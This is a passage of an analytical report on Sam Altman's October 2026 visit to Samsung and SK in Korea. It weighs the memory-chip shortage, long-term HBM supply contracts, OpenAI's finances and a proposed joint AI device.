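The $58 billion is the 76.8 trillion won of investment planned for 2026. These figures are rough because profit and cash don't arrive at the same time, as customers may pay months after delivery or put down deposits years before it. Earlier quarters of 2026 were also less profitable, so the total for the calendar year will be lower.

It is harder to tell whether Micron would reach Altman's figure. Its DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about 72% of SK hynix's. If its profits were in the same proportion, it would earn about $135 billion a year after tax and could invest only $35 billion of that before falling below the figure.

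The makers have all this cash because memory is scarce. It would pay for many factories, though a maker that builds too much risks another slump like the one in 2023. Altman can argue for more production, but the makers are likely to want firmer commitments from customers before they take that risk.

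## 31 October 2026: the meetings with Samsung and SK

Altman's trip lasted about a day. He landed on the night of Friday 30 October, according to Jie. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported an "afternoon" arrival, which is consistent with this because the Korean word covers noon to midnight. On Saturday he spoke to Samsung's executives in Yongin and had lunch in Seoul with SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won. Reporters expected him to leave for another country that afternoon, according to Yonhap's *깜짝 방한 올트먼이 삼성에 선물한 '코덱스 키보드' 눈길* (2026). Tom's Hardware mistakenly dates the Samsung session "Saturday, October 30"; that Saturday was the 31st.

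Accounts disagree about which meeting came first. Jie puts the Samsung meeting before the lunch, but 박 (2026) wrote in the ETNews article *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* that Altman's first appointment was with SK. The headline of 전 (2026), *짧은 방한에도 최태원 먼저 만난 올트먼...하이닉스·SKT 경영진도 한자리에*, also puts his meeting with Chey first, though the article itself doesn't give the order.

Jie's order is more likely. *삼성, 챗GPT 샘 올트먼과 'AI 혁신' 간담회…전사 AX 추진 가속* (황, 2026), a story from the news agency News1, was already reporting Samsung's statement that it had held the session at 14:02 on Saturday. The training center is roughly an hour's drive from central Seoul, so if Altman had eaten lunch in the city first, he would barely have reached Yongin by then. This isn't proof, because Samsung could have sent out its statement early, as companies sometimes do.

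Less is public about the lunch than about the Samsung session, for which Samsung released a statement and photographs. Reports of the lunch relied on unnamed business sources, who agreed that executives of SK hynix and SK Telecom were there. Nam (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's Codex keyboard gift to Samsung presidents draws attention*, places the lunch at SK's headquarters. But 박 (2026), in the Herald Business article *최태원, 샘 올트먼과 오찬…HBM·AI 데이터센터 협력 논의*, and 전 put it at an undisclosed place in Seoul. Nam may have confused the lunch with the October 2025 meeting, when Altman and Chey signed their agreements at the headquarters.

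### One visit in 2026

Dated reports support only one visit by Altman to Korea in 2026, the October trip, which ETNews called his first to Seoul in a year. However, on 11 November the Seoul newspaper Financial News wrote that he had come to Korea "repeatedly" that year.

Altman had planned to visit Korea in June. The Korea Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to visit Korea for talks with major tech firms* (2026) reported that he would make a two-day trip beginning on Sunday 14 June. On the Monday, he was to lecture at Samsung's office in Suwon on the effects of AI and how to use it to change the workplace. He was also to meet executives from Naver, which runs a big Korean web portal, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app. He postponed the trip for personal reasons, according to 박's *삼성 사장단 50명 만난 샘 올트먼…이재용의 'AI 경영' 속도* (iNews24, 2026).

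Altman did meet both Korean chairmen in July, but in San Francisco. Jay Y. Lee of Samsung visited OpenAI's headquarters, and Chey met Altman at a government-led AI summit, where they discussed long-term cooperation on AI infrastructure. A photograph may have added to the confusion. The Herald Business illustrated its story about the lunch with a picture of Altman and Chey at a Seoul hotel "last February". A reader would take that to mean February 2026, but the picture's file name contains the date 4 February 2025.

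| Date | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Altman and Chey | Seoul |
| 1 October 2025 | Altman signs agreements with Samsung and SK | Seoul |
| 14–15 June 2026 | Lecture at Samsung, talks with Naver and Kakao | Korea (postponed) |
| July 2026 | Altman with Lee, and separately with Chey | San Francisco |
| 30–31 October 2026 | Samsung seminar, lunch with Chey | Yongin and Seoul |

### The seminar and its guests

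Samsung's guests were about 50 presidents of its companies in electronics, finance and biotechnology. According to TechRadar, the broadcaster SBS named two from the chip business: Jun Young-hyun, the vice chairman who runs Samsung Electronics' chip division, and Song Yong-ho, who heads that division's AI Center. None of the reports mentions Jay Y. Lee as a guest.

According to ETNews, Altman brought four executives. Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president for hardware, had given the keynote at Samsung's AI Forum a month earlier. The others were Arvind KC, the chief people officer; Kiran Mani, who runs the business in Asia-Pacific and Japan; and Andreas Hartl, the vice president for sales in the same region.

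The session's official theme was "The Next 10 Years Shaped by AI: The Enterprise's Choice". Samsung described it as one of a series of leadership seminars, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026). It was part of a program Samsung began in June to bring AI into research, production, marketing and office work.

Before Altman joined them, the presidents had their second intensive practical lesson in AI, following one in June. They practiced using AI to organize scattered management documents into a personal "knowledge repository" to consult when making decisions, and compared how their companies used AI. Samsung has extended the training to about 2,300 other executives and plans to finish training all employees by February 2027, 박 reported on iNews24.

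By Samsung's account, the presidents and Altman discussed where AI was heading, what markets it might create, how it would change decision-making, and what skills managers would need. Altman told them that a company would gain a lasting advantage by using AI to move faster and make better products than its competitors, not just by adopting it. He also said he hoped to deepen cooperation with Samsung, according to Jie. Samsung announced no new supply agreement.

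Altman gave the presidents a Codex Micro, a small keypad for controlling the coding agent Codex. OpenAI designed it with the keyboard maker Work Louder and sells it for $230, though it had sold out before the visit. It has 13 keys, a joystick, and a dial that sets how long the AI reasons before acting. Lights in the keys show whether an agent is thinking, working, waiting for an answer or finished. Users can press keys to accept or reject the agent's changes, or to talk to it. Altman said people who give computers spoken instructions may no longer need a whole keyboard, Yonhap reported. OpenAI released a photograph of him handing Song a keypad.

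### The leaked questions and answers

Much more detail came out on 11 November in Financial News' *샘 올트먼 "삼성과 포스트 스마트폰 만들고 싶다"* (2026). The newspaper had obtained a record of the questions and answers that followed the talk, but did not say who had supplied it or whether it was a transcript or notes. The article includes no comment from Samsung or OpenAI and mixes direct quotations with paraphrase. Altman presumably spoke English and Financial News printed his words in Korean, so English versions of the quotations have been translated twice.

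The newspaper led with Altman's proposal that Samsung and OpenAI make an AI device together, but most of his reported advice was about running a company. He told the presidents to go "all in" on AI and to let it carry out whole processes instead of giving it to employees as a tool. He said that using AI as a tool brings a gain of two or three times, while putting it in charge of the whole process can bring up to 100 times.

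He gave OpenAI as an example, saying it had brought AI into all its work three months earlier, which would be around the end of July. He said employees now enter their priorities, and the AI gathers the context and does the work. When someone asks Codex for more staff, he added, it is getting to the point of demanding proof of "why the job can't be done". The Korean sentence doesn't specify who can't do the job, but he most likely meant that managers must show why the AI can't do it before they hire a person. Financial News took this as a sign that AI can now make management decisions. The remark doesn't go that far, because a company can set up software to challenge every request for staff without letting it decide who gets hired.

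Altman also warned against waiting. He said that when mobile computing arrived, the companies that moved first survived, and most of those that were one or two years late lost their place. He expected that in three to five years, no company would stay competitive unless it was built around AI.

Samsung, the company Altman was addressing, is an exception to this claim. It released its first Android phone in 2009, two years after the iPhone, and went on to become the world's largest smartphone maker. Nokia was selling smartphones years before Apple and lost nearly the whole market. Altman said "most", so one exception doesn't refute him.

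The presidents asked Altman what the biggest bottleneck to expanding AI was and how OpenAI deals with pressure for returns while it invests so heavily. Financial News printed both questions without his answers. He could have answered the first with memory, which OpenAI's Brad Lightcap had named as the bottleneck in March.

That evening the newspaper reported in a second exclusive that the Samsung presidents had handwritten messages after meeting Altman, resolving to carry out a "great AI transformation". Samsung had been using that phrase for its own program since June, so the messages are weak evidence that Altman changed anybody's mind.

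### How plausible is a gain of 100 times?

The figure of 100 comes with no data. Financial News' headline material presents it as a promise that productivity rises a hundredfold when AI takes over a whole process. In the article's direct quotation, Altman proposes only that companies test the idea, saying they "have to see whether" AI can do the work 100 times faster and at a low price if it leads the whole process.

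His contrast between 2–3 times and 100 times does have some logic to it. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the hours that people spend on a task, and its own share takes no time at all. The task then gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

If AI takes over half the hours, the gain is a factor of two. With two thirds it is three, and with nine tenths it is ten. A gain of 100 requires AI to take over 99% of the hours. On a job that used to take 100 hours, people can then spend only one hour in total on instructions, corrections and approval. If a manager insists on spending three hours checking the result, the gain is at most about 33. To get from three to 100, a company therefore has to take people out of the process almost entirely, which is what Altman was recommending. A better tool isn't enough if employees still do a third of the work.

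The risk grows with the gain. Someone who has one hour to check what used to be 100 hours of work will miss mistakes that people would have noticed while doing it. Whether that matters depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious the errors are.

Much of Samsung's work also can't go 100 times faster, however good the AI is. In an invented example, a new chip takes 20 months from first design to sale, with 12 months of desk work and 8 months of making and testing samples. AI that did the desk work 100 times faster would cut those 12 months to about four days, but making and testing samples would still take 8 months. The whole project would take 8.1 months instead of 20, which is about 2.5 times faster. So even if AI did all the desk work, Samsung's speedup would be in the range Altman gave for AI used only as a tool.

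Samsung's biotechnology business has a similar limit, because it makes drugs in living cells that take weeks to grow. But nearly all the work on an insurance claim is reading documents and deciding, so Samsung's insurers could get much closer to 100 than its chip factories could, at least for simple claims.

Speed is also different from productivity, which measures output against all inputs, including computing. If 100 AI agents each do a hundredth of a job at the same time, the job finishes 100 times sooner but uses as much computing as one agent doing it alone. In the Korean quotation, "100 times faster" appears beside "at a low price", and it isn't clear whether the 100 also applies to the price.

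OpenAI's own three months aren't enough to show that the advice is good, because Financial News reported no figures for what the company had gained, such as products released or costs saved. Altman also had a commercial interest in giving the advice. Samsung was already one of the largest users of ChatGPT, and a customer that hands over whole processes uses far more of OpenAI's services than one whose employees ask an occasional question. To serve that customer, OpenAI would need more HBM, which Samsung makes. The advice could still be good, but Samsung would do well to try it on a few processes and measure the results before adopting it across the company.

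### Was the visit about memory?

According to TechRadar, Bloomberg described the visit as an effort to deepen cooperation on memory chips and AI infrastructure during a worldwide shortage. Tom's Hardware cited the same Bloomberg report and stated that purpose as fact in its headline, so the two articles don't count as separate confirmations. *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026), from Taipei, also tied the trip to tightening supplies.

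Samsung probably arranged the session before that week's public statements about memory supply. Samsung and SK hynix had told investors that week how little memory they had left to sell, and two days before the meeting Altman had complained on a podcast about how the world shares out its DRAM. Samsung can't have assembled 50 company presidents at two days' notice, and the seminar looks a lot like the lecture that Altman postponed in June. Memory was also scarce throughout 2026, so a visit in almost any month would have seemed well timed.

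Jun's presence means little for similar reasons. He runs Samsung's chip division, so he would attend a seminar for Samsung's top executives whatever Altman had come to discuss. Ho's presence is more significant because a lecture on management doesn't need a vice president for hardware, and the chips his team designs can't work without HBM. He may have come to discuss those chips. OpenAI develops them with Broadcom, but in September Harrison Kim of OpenAI Korea had spoken of "joint production and research" with Samsung on the next generation, which could mean memory, manufacturing or both.

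The other three OpenAI executives fit the official program better. A chief people officer can explain how a company reorganizes its staff around AI, and two of the four are in charge of OpenAI's business in the region. So besides the seminar and the search for memory, the visit had a simpler purpose, which was to look after one of OpenAI's biggest customers in front of the people who decide what the rest of Samsung buys. That purpose also fits the audience, which included insurers and drug makers, who have no say over memory chips. Altman is unlikely to have negotiated chip prices in front of 50 people, though he could have spoken to Jun privately before or after.

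The lunch is the best evidence that the meetings were about memory. Chey had organized no seminar, and he was joined by executives from the two companies that had signed agreements with OpenAI a year before, for HBM and for a data center. At least one of these projects probably came up. 권 (2026), in *최태원 SK 회장, 샘 올트먼과 오찬…AI 협력 확대 주목*, thought they might have reviewed the progress of both. This is a reasonable guess, but all the Korean reports say that what they discussed has not been disclosed. They could also have spent the whole lunch on the data center, which was running late.

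Neither side confirmed any discussion of chip prices or investment commitments, TechRadar noted, citing the Korea Herald. This is weak evidence that they didn't discuss them, because companies rarely announce unfinished negotiations. But when OpenAI, Samsung and SK signed documents in October 2025, they publicized them the same day. Their silence this time suggests that they signed nothing of that size.

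Altman could have had memory in mind without negotiating anything. An industry source told Jie that buyers have less flexibility in a shortage, which makes long-term relationships with Samsung and SK hynix more important. SK hynix still had capacity outside its long-term agreements, but it had more interested customers than it could supply and had to choose among them. Altman therefore had good reason to use a lunch to improve OpenAI's chances of being chosen.

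## From letters of intent to binding supply: contracts and money

Anyone who wants a lot of memory from Samsung or SK hynix in 2027 has to compete with companies that have signed five-year contracts and paid deposits. OpenAI's only public supply agreements with the two are still the letters of intent from October 2025. OpenAI uses a great deal of HBM anyway, mostly through other companies' contracts.

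### How memory reaches OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's HBM comes inside accelerators. Nvidia or AMD buys the memory, and OpenAI buys the finished accelerators or rents them from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle. OpenAI doesn't have to negotiate with the memory makers this way, but their prices still affect its costs. In November AMD said it was discussing with large customers how to share the rising cost of HBM, according to *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정* (박, 2026). AMD has long-term contracts with some of its memory suppliers, so even a chip company with secure supply may pass on part of the increase.

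The memory for OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, may come through Broadcom. Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* reported that Samsung and Broadcom signed a five-year memorandum of understanding in July 2026 for $200 billion of memory and foundry services. Samsung said the memory would include HBM for Broadcom's next generation of accelerators. Jalapeño's successors could be among them, but Broadcom also develops accelerators with other companies, including Google.

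OpenAI could also buy memory directly. HBM is useful only alongside a processor, so OpenAI would have to match every order with production of Jalapeño at TSMC. Ordinary DRAM is simpler to use because the modules plug into any compatible server.

A direct contract could therefore give OpenAI much less extra memory than the amount it contracts for. Suppose Samsung makes 100 stacks of HBM and sells 60 to Nvidia, and OpenAI gets a quarter of Nvidia's accelerators, which contain 15 stacks. If OpenAI contracts for 20 stacks directly and Samsung takes them all from Nvidia's share, Nvidia has 40 left, and OpenAI's quarter falls to 10. OpenAI now has 30 stacks, a gain of 15 instead of 20. Nvidia's other customers have lost 15, and Samsung's total output is still 100. If the 20 stacks had come out of what Broadcom was buying for Jalapeño, OpenAI would have gained nothing except perhaps a better price.

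A contract adds to the world's supply only if it leads Samsung to make HBM that it would not have made otherwise. Samsung can do this fairly quickly by moving wafers from ordinary DRAM, leaving less for PC and phone makers. According to 董, Samsung's Kim Jae-june told analysts in July that a new factory takes more than three years to start production. A contract signed at the end of 2026 would therefore mostly affect who gets existing output until about 2030.

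### Spot, quarterly and long-term sales

Traders and smaller manufacturers buy standard DRAM on the spot market, where prices change daily and sellers can deliver within days. There is hardly any spot market for HBM because its makers have to qualify their stacks for each customer's accelerator. Large buyers of standard DRAM negotiate contract prices every quarter, while HBM makers have usually settled volumes and prices a year at a time.

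The industry has long had "long-term agreements," but Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the name a misnomer. At an investor conference in August, he said the old agreements lasted 12 months and could not force anyone to buy, iNews24 reported. Most of Micron's new "strategic customer agreements" run for about five years, until the end of 2030. They are take-or-pay contracts, so customers pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take delivery. Most also set minimum and maximum prices, and Mehrotra said customers have no exit clause.

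To see what such a contract does, take a buyer that commits to 100 million GB a year with a floor of $10 per GB and a ceiling of $20. (The numbers are invented.)

- If the market price goes to $30, the buyer pays $20 and saves $1 billion.
- If the market price falls to $5, the buyer pays $10, or $1 billion for memory worth $500 million.
- If the price falls to $5 and the buyer needs only half the memory, it still owes $1 billion, which is $20 for every gigabyte it uses.

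The third case is the dangerous one for an AI company, because prices would probably fall at the same time as its need for memory. Mehrotra said the gross margin at Micron's floor prices would still be well above any previous industry peak.

Samsung's terms may protect the seller even more. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarizing a comparison by Goldman Sachs, reported in August that Samsung limits price falls to 5% a quarter and sets no limit on rises. If the market price halved overnight, a contract price falling by 5% each quarter would take three and a half years to fall that far. But TrendForce found that several American cloud companies have agreements that limit increases. The terms probably differ between customers and products, and the summary may have simplified them.

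Buyers accept such terms because they have few alternatives. Han (2026) reports in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that the shortage had spread from HBM to nearly every kind of memory by the end of June. Samsung said in July that almost every customer wanted a long-term agreement and that it could not satisfy them all.

### Who has signed

The memory makers have disclosed more about their contracts than about their customers. Much of the table comes from *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026), which compares the contracts. Later customer counts come from the October earnings calls, and the figures for SanDisk, which makes flash storage rather than DRAM, come from 华尔街见闻.

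| Supplier | Customers | Usual length | Disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 16 agreements, with buyers including General Motors | Most to the end of 2030 | Take-or-pay; price bands; about $100 billion minimum value for 14 of them; $22 billion in deposits and financial commitments |
| Samsung | 10 large customers, with 10 more negotiating | 5 years, extended by a year every year | Prepayments; price floors for ordinary memory |
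| SK hynix | 14 large customers | 5 years | Prices, deposits and structure vary by customer |
| SanDisk (flash) | 8 agreements | Over 4 years on average | $93.9 billion minimum revenue; over $11 billion in financial guarantees |

Customers have already started paying. Micron's $22 billion includes $18 billion in cash. Samsung had received about a quarter of its agreed prepayments by its July earnings call. Its total advances, which may include some for products other than memory, rose 70.4% in the first half of the year, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*.

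OpenAI could already be one of Samsung's ten customers. In July Samsung said it had signed with five large data center companies and was close to finishing talks with five AI companies, but it named none of them. People in the industry took the first five to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom as possible members of the second group. By October Samsung had ten signed contracts, the number it would have if all five AI companies had signed. But 권 also reported that the agreements were spreading to phone, car and network equipment makers, so some of the new signatures may have come from them instead of the AI companies.

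OpenAI probably benefits from other companies' contracts. If the guess about the first five is right, Samsung has committed memory to Microsoft and Oracle, which both provide computing capacity to OpenAI. Some of the memory that OpenAI will use in 2028 may therefore already be under a binding contract, though OpenAI can't decide where the cloud companies put it.

The largest sums announced in 2026 come from less definite agreements. At a July summit in San Francisco, which Altman attended, the Korean government announced $950 billion of chip deals over five years, including Broadcom's $200 billion and $750 billion that SK would supply to Nvidia and other technology companies. The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, described this "cooperation" as a kind of long-term purchase contract and said the Korean companies had secured firm advance orders, according to *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI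 3대 프로젝트' 가동(종합)* (송, 2026).

The documents sound weaker than that. Samsung's agreement with Broadcom is a memorandum of understanding, and SK and Nvidia signed letters of intent, which *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM* (Chen, 2026) also reported. OpenAI signed the same kinds of document in 2025, but its letters lacked the price and duration that these include. The SK figure is also believable. It averages $150 billion a year, about half of SK hynix's current annualized revenue, and the company says its long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

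### The bill for one gigawatt

One gigawatt of Jalapeños needs roughly 166 million GB of HBM, which is 1.23 billion gigabits in the binary units that memory makers use. Buyers and sellers negotiate HBM prices privately, so the best guide is TrendForce's forecast for HBM4 in 2027, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per GB. At those prices, the memory would cost:

1.23 billion × $3 = $3.7 billion

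1.23 billion × $5.50 = $6.8 billion.

The 2027 prices already include the 121% rise that TrendForce forecasts for the average price of HBM. Dividing the 2027 cost by 2.21 gives an estimated $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion at 2026 prices.

This understates the 2026 bill, because part of the 121% comes from customers switching to HBM4, and Jalapeño uses HBM4 in both years. In the earlier invented example, the price of an identical chip rises by only about 60%.

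| Price basis | HBM for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| 2027 prices | $3.7–6.8 billion |
| 2026 prices, if identical chips rise by 60% | $2.3–4.2 billion |
| 2026 prices, if identical chips rise by 121% | $1.7–3.1 billion |

If HBM prices rise 60% from 2026 to 2027, OpenAI would pay about $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion more per gigawatt by buying in 2027 instead of 2026. At 2027 prices, the HBM for its 10-gigawatt program with Broadcom would cost $37 billion to $68 billion, though OpenAI would buy it over several years and prices will change again.

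Memory's share of the total depends on what else the buyer is building. OpenAI budgeted $500 billion for 10 gigawatts of Stargate, or $50 billion per gigawatt, so the HBM would be 7–14% of the cost. Even if the ordinary DRAM in the servers cost as much per gigabyte as HBM4, the two together would be at most about 25%. TrendForce estimates that memory makes up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. That figure includes flash storage and the memory in many ordinary servers, while OpenAI's design uses relatively little ordinary DRAM. The Stargate budget also dates from before the price rise. These differences may not explain the whole gap, though, and 47% looks high for a data center full of Jalapeños.

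### OpenAI's money

OpenAI has plenty of cash for a deposit on memory, but it is much less clear whether it can pay for everything else it has promised to buy.

OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The $122 billion it raised from investors in March 2026 would cover nearly six years of losses at that rate, but it won't last nearly that long because OpenAI is growing and building quickly. PitchBook counts more than $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations for OpenAI, over nine times what it raised in March.

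OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since 2025. By the end of November 2026 it had reached an annual rate of about $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month, roughly twice the monthly figure PitchBook gave earlier in the year. But the rate was no higher than two months before, and OpenAI's results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The obligations PitchBook counted equal 23 years of revenue at $50 billion a year.

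The pause in growth could be due to a shortage of computing capacity or to customers becoming less eager to pay. In September, OpenAI turned away customers for its most expensive subscription because it lacked capacity. If capacity is holding back revenue, more memory would help OpenAI grow, and paying a high price for it could be sensible. But if customers are less eager to pay, a five-year take-or-pay contract would add to OpenAI's fixed costs just as its income disappointed. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

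OpenAI's management has noticed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's north star (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). The phrase presumably means that money expected years from now counts for less than money received this year.

OpenAI plans to list on the stock market in 2027. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company took the first formal step in June 2026 with a confidential filing, which lets regulators examine its documents before the public sees them. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On those terms, OpenAI sold less than 1% of itself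 for enough money to buy the HBM for at least 1.6 gigawatts at 2027 prices. It can afford memory for its next few data centers as long as investors value it this highly. It would have trouble if the valuation fell, because it relies on new investment to cover the costs that its customers' payments don't.

Jie wrote that Altman came to Korea needing both memory and billions of dollars for infrastructure, at a time when investors wanted clearer returns on AI spending. In late November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer, as Nvidia has done by investing in OpenAI, which uses its accelerators. The Bank also said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than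 $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Those debts are relevant because some of the companies are building data centers that they expect OpenAI to pay for.

### What Samsung would gain and risk

Samsung already has more orders for HBM than it can fill, so it can sell its 2027 output without OpenAI. A contract would be more valuable later, when new factories open and the shortage may be easing. OpenAI is also designing its own chips, which could bring Samsung foundry work and make its memory business less dependent on Nvidia. A supplier that joins the design of an accelerator early and works with the customer for years is hard to replace, and an industry source quoted by iNews24 says memory makers increasingly work this way.

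Samsung asks for prepayments mainly so that customers have something to lose if they back out. It doesn't need their cash to build, since it had 167.6 trillion won (about $116 billion) in net cash in mid-2026.

A deposit in line with Micron's contracts would protect Samsung only partly. Suppose OpenAI agreed to buy $5 billion of HBM a year for five years, about enough for one gigawatt of Jalapeños each year. Micron's deposits and other commitments come to roughly 22% of the minimum value of its contracts. At the same ratio, OpenAI would put down $5.5 billion of the $25 billion total, enough for a little over a year of purchases. If OpenAI ran out of money after two years, Samsung would be left with about $9.5 billion of sales that the deposit didn't cover.

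If OpenAI failed during a shortage, it would hardly matter to Samsung, because another customer would take the memory the same week. But OpenAI is most likely to fail when demand for AI falls generally, and other customers would then be cutting their orders too. Samsung would have expensive new factories, low prices and a legal claim against a company that couldn't pay, so a contract with no exit clause would give it little protection.

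Bank of America is more optimistic, 박 reported. It sees long-term contracts as a key reason for memory prices to become less volatile, because they limit how far prices can fall but let them rise with the market during shortages. This should hold in an ordinary downturn, when Microsoft or Google can afford to honor a contract it regrets, but it is less certain with customers that pay with investors' money.

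Samsung plans to put only 60–70% of its capacity under long-term contracts and keep the rest flexible, which limits its exposure. That leaves some room for OpenAI, although existing customers are also asking for more than Samsung can supply. A binding contract would give OpenAI a firmer claim on supply, but it might have to pay for memory it didn't need if its models became more efficient or its growth slowed.

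### Since the visit

TechRadar found no deal a week after Altman's trip. By early December 2026, neither Samsung nor SK appears to have announced a new agreement with OpenAI on supply, investment or financing. A private contract is possible, since Samsung doesn't name its long-term customers. OpenAI's stock market listing may show whether one exists, because American rules require a company going public to disclose its important contracts and large purchase commitments, although it can black out prices and some other terms.

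## November 2026: the proposal for a joint AI device

Altman told Samsung's presidents in Yongin that he wanted to make "a joint device" in close cooperation with Samsung, according to leaked questions and answers that Financial News reported on 11 November. This was reportedly the only concrete project he offered them, and it was a consumer product rather than a supply deal.

### Altman's words and the newspaper's

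The presidents had asked Altman what kind of device would become an AI companion. He said it would be, in translation, "the next version of the smartphone". He wanted AI, rather than apps, to manage a person's physical and virtual life without waiting for requests. The device would intrude as little as possible and take in information from the physical world.

Today, a traveler whose flight is delayed opens the airline's app, then a calendar, then a messaging app. On Altman's device, the AI would presumably notice the delay, work out which meeting no longer fits and offer to move it. The AI would have to know a lot about its owner, because an assistant that often guesses wrong would be a nuisance.

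Altman acknowledged this problem only in part. He said society had to manage the privacy issues and people's over-reliance on AI. But much of the privacy problem would be OpenAI's to solve, because although governments can pass laws, the company would decide what the device records, what it sends to a data center and how long to keep the data.

He expected AI glasses to be great for personal productivity, but said he feels uncomfortable when someone he is talking to is looking at something else, as if technology had come between them. His personal reaction doesn't mean OpenAI has ruled glasses out. The Information reported in February that the company was considering them, along with a speaker and a lamp, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

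Altman doesn't mention Apple in any of his quoted remarks. Financial News interpreted the proposal as a wish to challenge Apple's dominance, and "AI alliance" is also the newspaper's phrase. Its headline attributes "post-smartphone" to Altman, but seems to combine his separate remarks in the article about a "joint device" with Samsung and the smartphone's next version. The article doesn't make clear whether he proposed the joint device in answer to the question about companions or at another point.

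Financial News also assumed that Altman meant the device OpenAI is already preparing for 2027, which it described as most likely a screenless speaker smaller than a palm. Later that day, Miranda (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman (OpenAI) quiere que Samsung le ayude a crear el sucesor* that Altman himself had given Samsung's executives hints about the speaker, and that this confirmed earlier rumors. Financial News didn't attribute the speaker to Altman, so its article doesn't confirm anything about the product.

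### OpenAI's own devices

OpenAI develops hardware with Jony Ive, who led design at Apple when it created the iPhone. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a startup Ive had co-founded, for almost $6.5 billion in stock. The deal brought in about 55 engineers and designers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sees visions of Jony Ive* (2025). *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025) announced that the io team had joined OpenAI that July, while Ive and his design firm LoveFrom stayed independent and took on design work across the company. A year later the hardware team had grown to more than 400 people, according to *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！果链深度参与，苹果烙印满满？* (2026), a post by the tech blog 雷科技 published on 凤凰网.

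OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Joanna Stern in July 2026 that the company was working on a "family of devices" that were "coming soon". Gangwar (2026) reported in *Not just one* that he wouldn't say what form they would take. OpenAI gave its firmest date in a trademark lawsuit, where it said its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. It had originally aimed for 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026).

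Most of what is public about the speaker comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. In July they described a portable speaker with a camera, other sensors and a rechargeable battery, which would learn about its owner from emails and other personal data. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarizes the report, in which Bloomberg also said that about five products were in development, including a possible smartphone replacement. In August Bloomberg reported that the speaker was shaped like a doughnut, was the size of a hockey puck, had moving parts and would cost $300 to $400, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026).

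A public statement gives this a little support. An executive of Luxshare, a Chinese company that makes AirPods and iPhones for Apple, told investors in August that custom products for a foreign AI model company would contribute noticeably to Luxshare's results in 2027. He didn't name OpenAI, though 雷科技 thought the connection was clear.

The phone is less certain. On 19 November the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, citing supply-chain sources, reported that FIH Mobile, a Foxconn subsidiary, had won an order to help assemble it. Another Chinese outlet, Cailian Press, expected a launch in late 2027 or 2028 (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI’s Reported AI Phone*). Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*).

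The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had earlier named Luxshare as the phone's exclusive manufacturer. The day before the FIH report, however, another Chinese newspaper reported that Luxshare might have declined the assembly work because of how it wanted to use its resources, according to 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI进军手机市场，富士康旗下公司接单* (2026). The two November reports agree, but both rely on unnamed supply-chain sources, possibly the same people.

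| Claim | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI took over io's team, and Ive has design duties | Confirmed | OpenAI's letter (Altman and Ive) |
| OpenAI is developing several devices | Confirmed | Brockman, on the record (Gangwar) |
| No device will ship before the end of February 2027 | Confirmed | OpenAI's court filing (MacRumors) |
| The first device is a screenless speaker | Reported | Bloomberg's unnamed sources (Horne, PYMNTS) |
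| FIH will help assemble an OpenAI phone | Reported | Unnamed supply-chain sources (Keverenge) |
| Altman proposed a joint device to Samsung | Reported | Leaked record (Financial News) |

The speaker and the phone could plausibly be the first in Brockman's family of devices, but Samsung's role is less clear. Altman's "next version of the smartphone" sounds like the phone, or whatever OpenAI hopes will replace phones, rather than a speaker that people carry from room to room. But if FIH is assembling the phone, Samsung isn't needed to do so, and much of the design must already be settled for a launch in late 2027.

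Samsung could still supply parts for either product. It could also build OpenAI's software deeply into a Galaxy phone, or help develop something new that probably wouldn't appear before 2028. A new product would raise the awkward question of who designs it. 雷科技 wrote that Ive makes the final decisions on most of OpenAI's hardware design, and Samsung has its own designers.

### What the device has to contain

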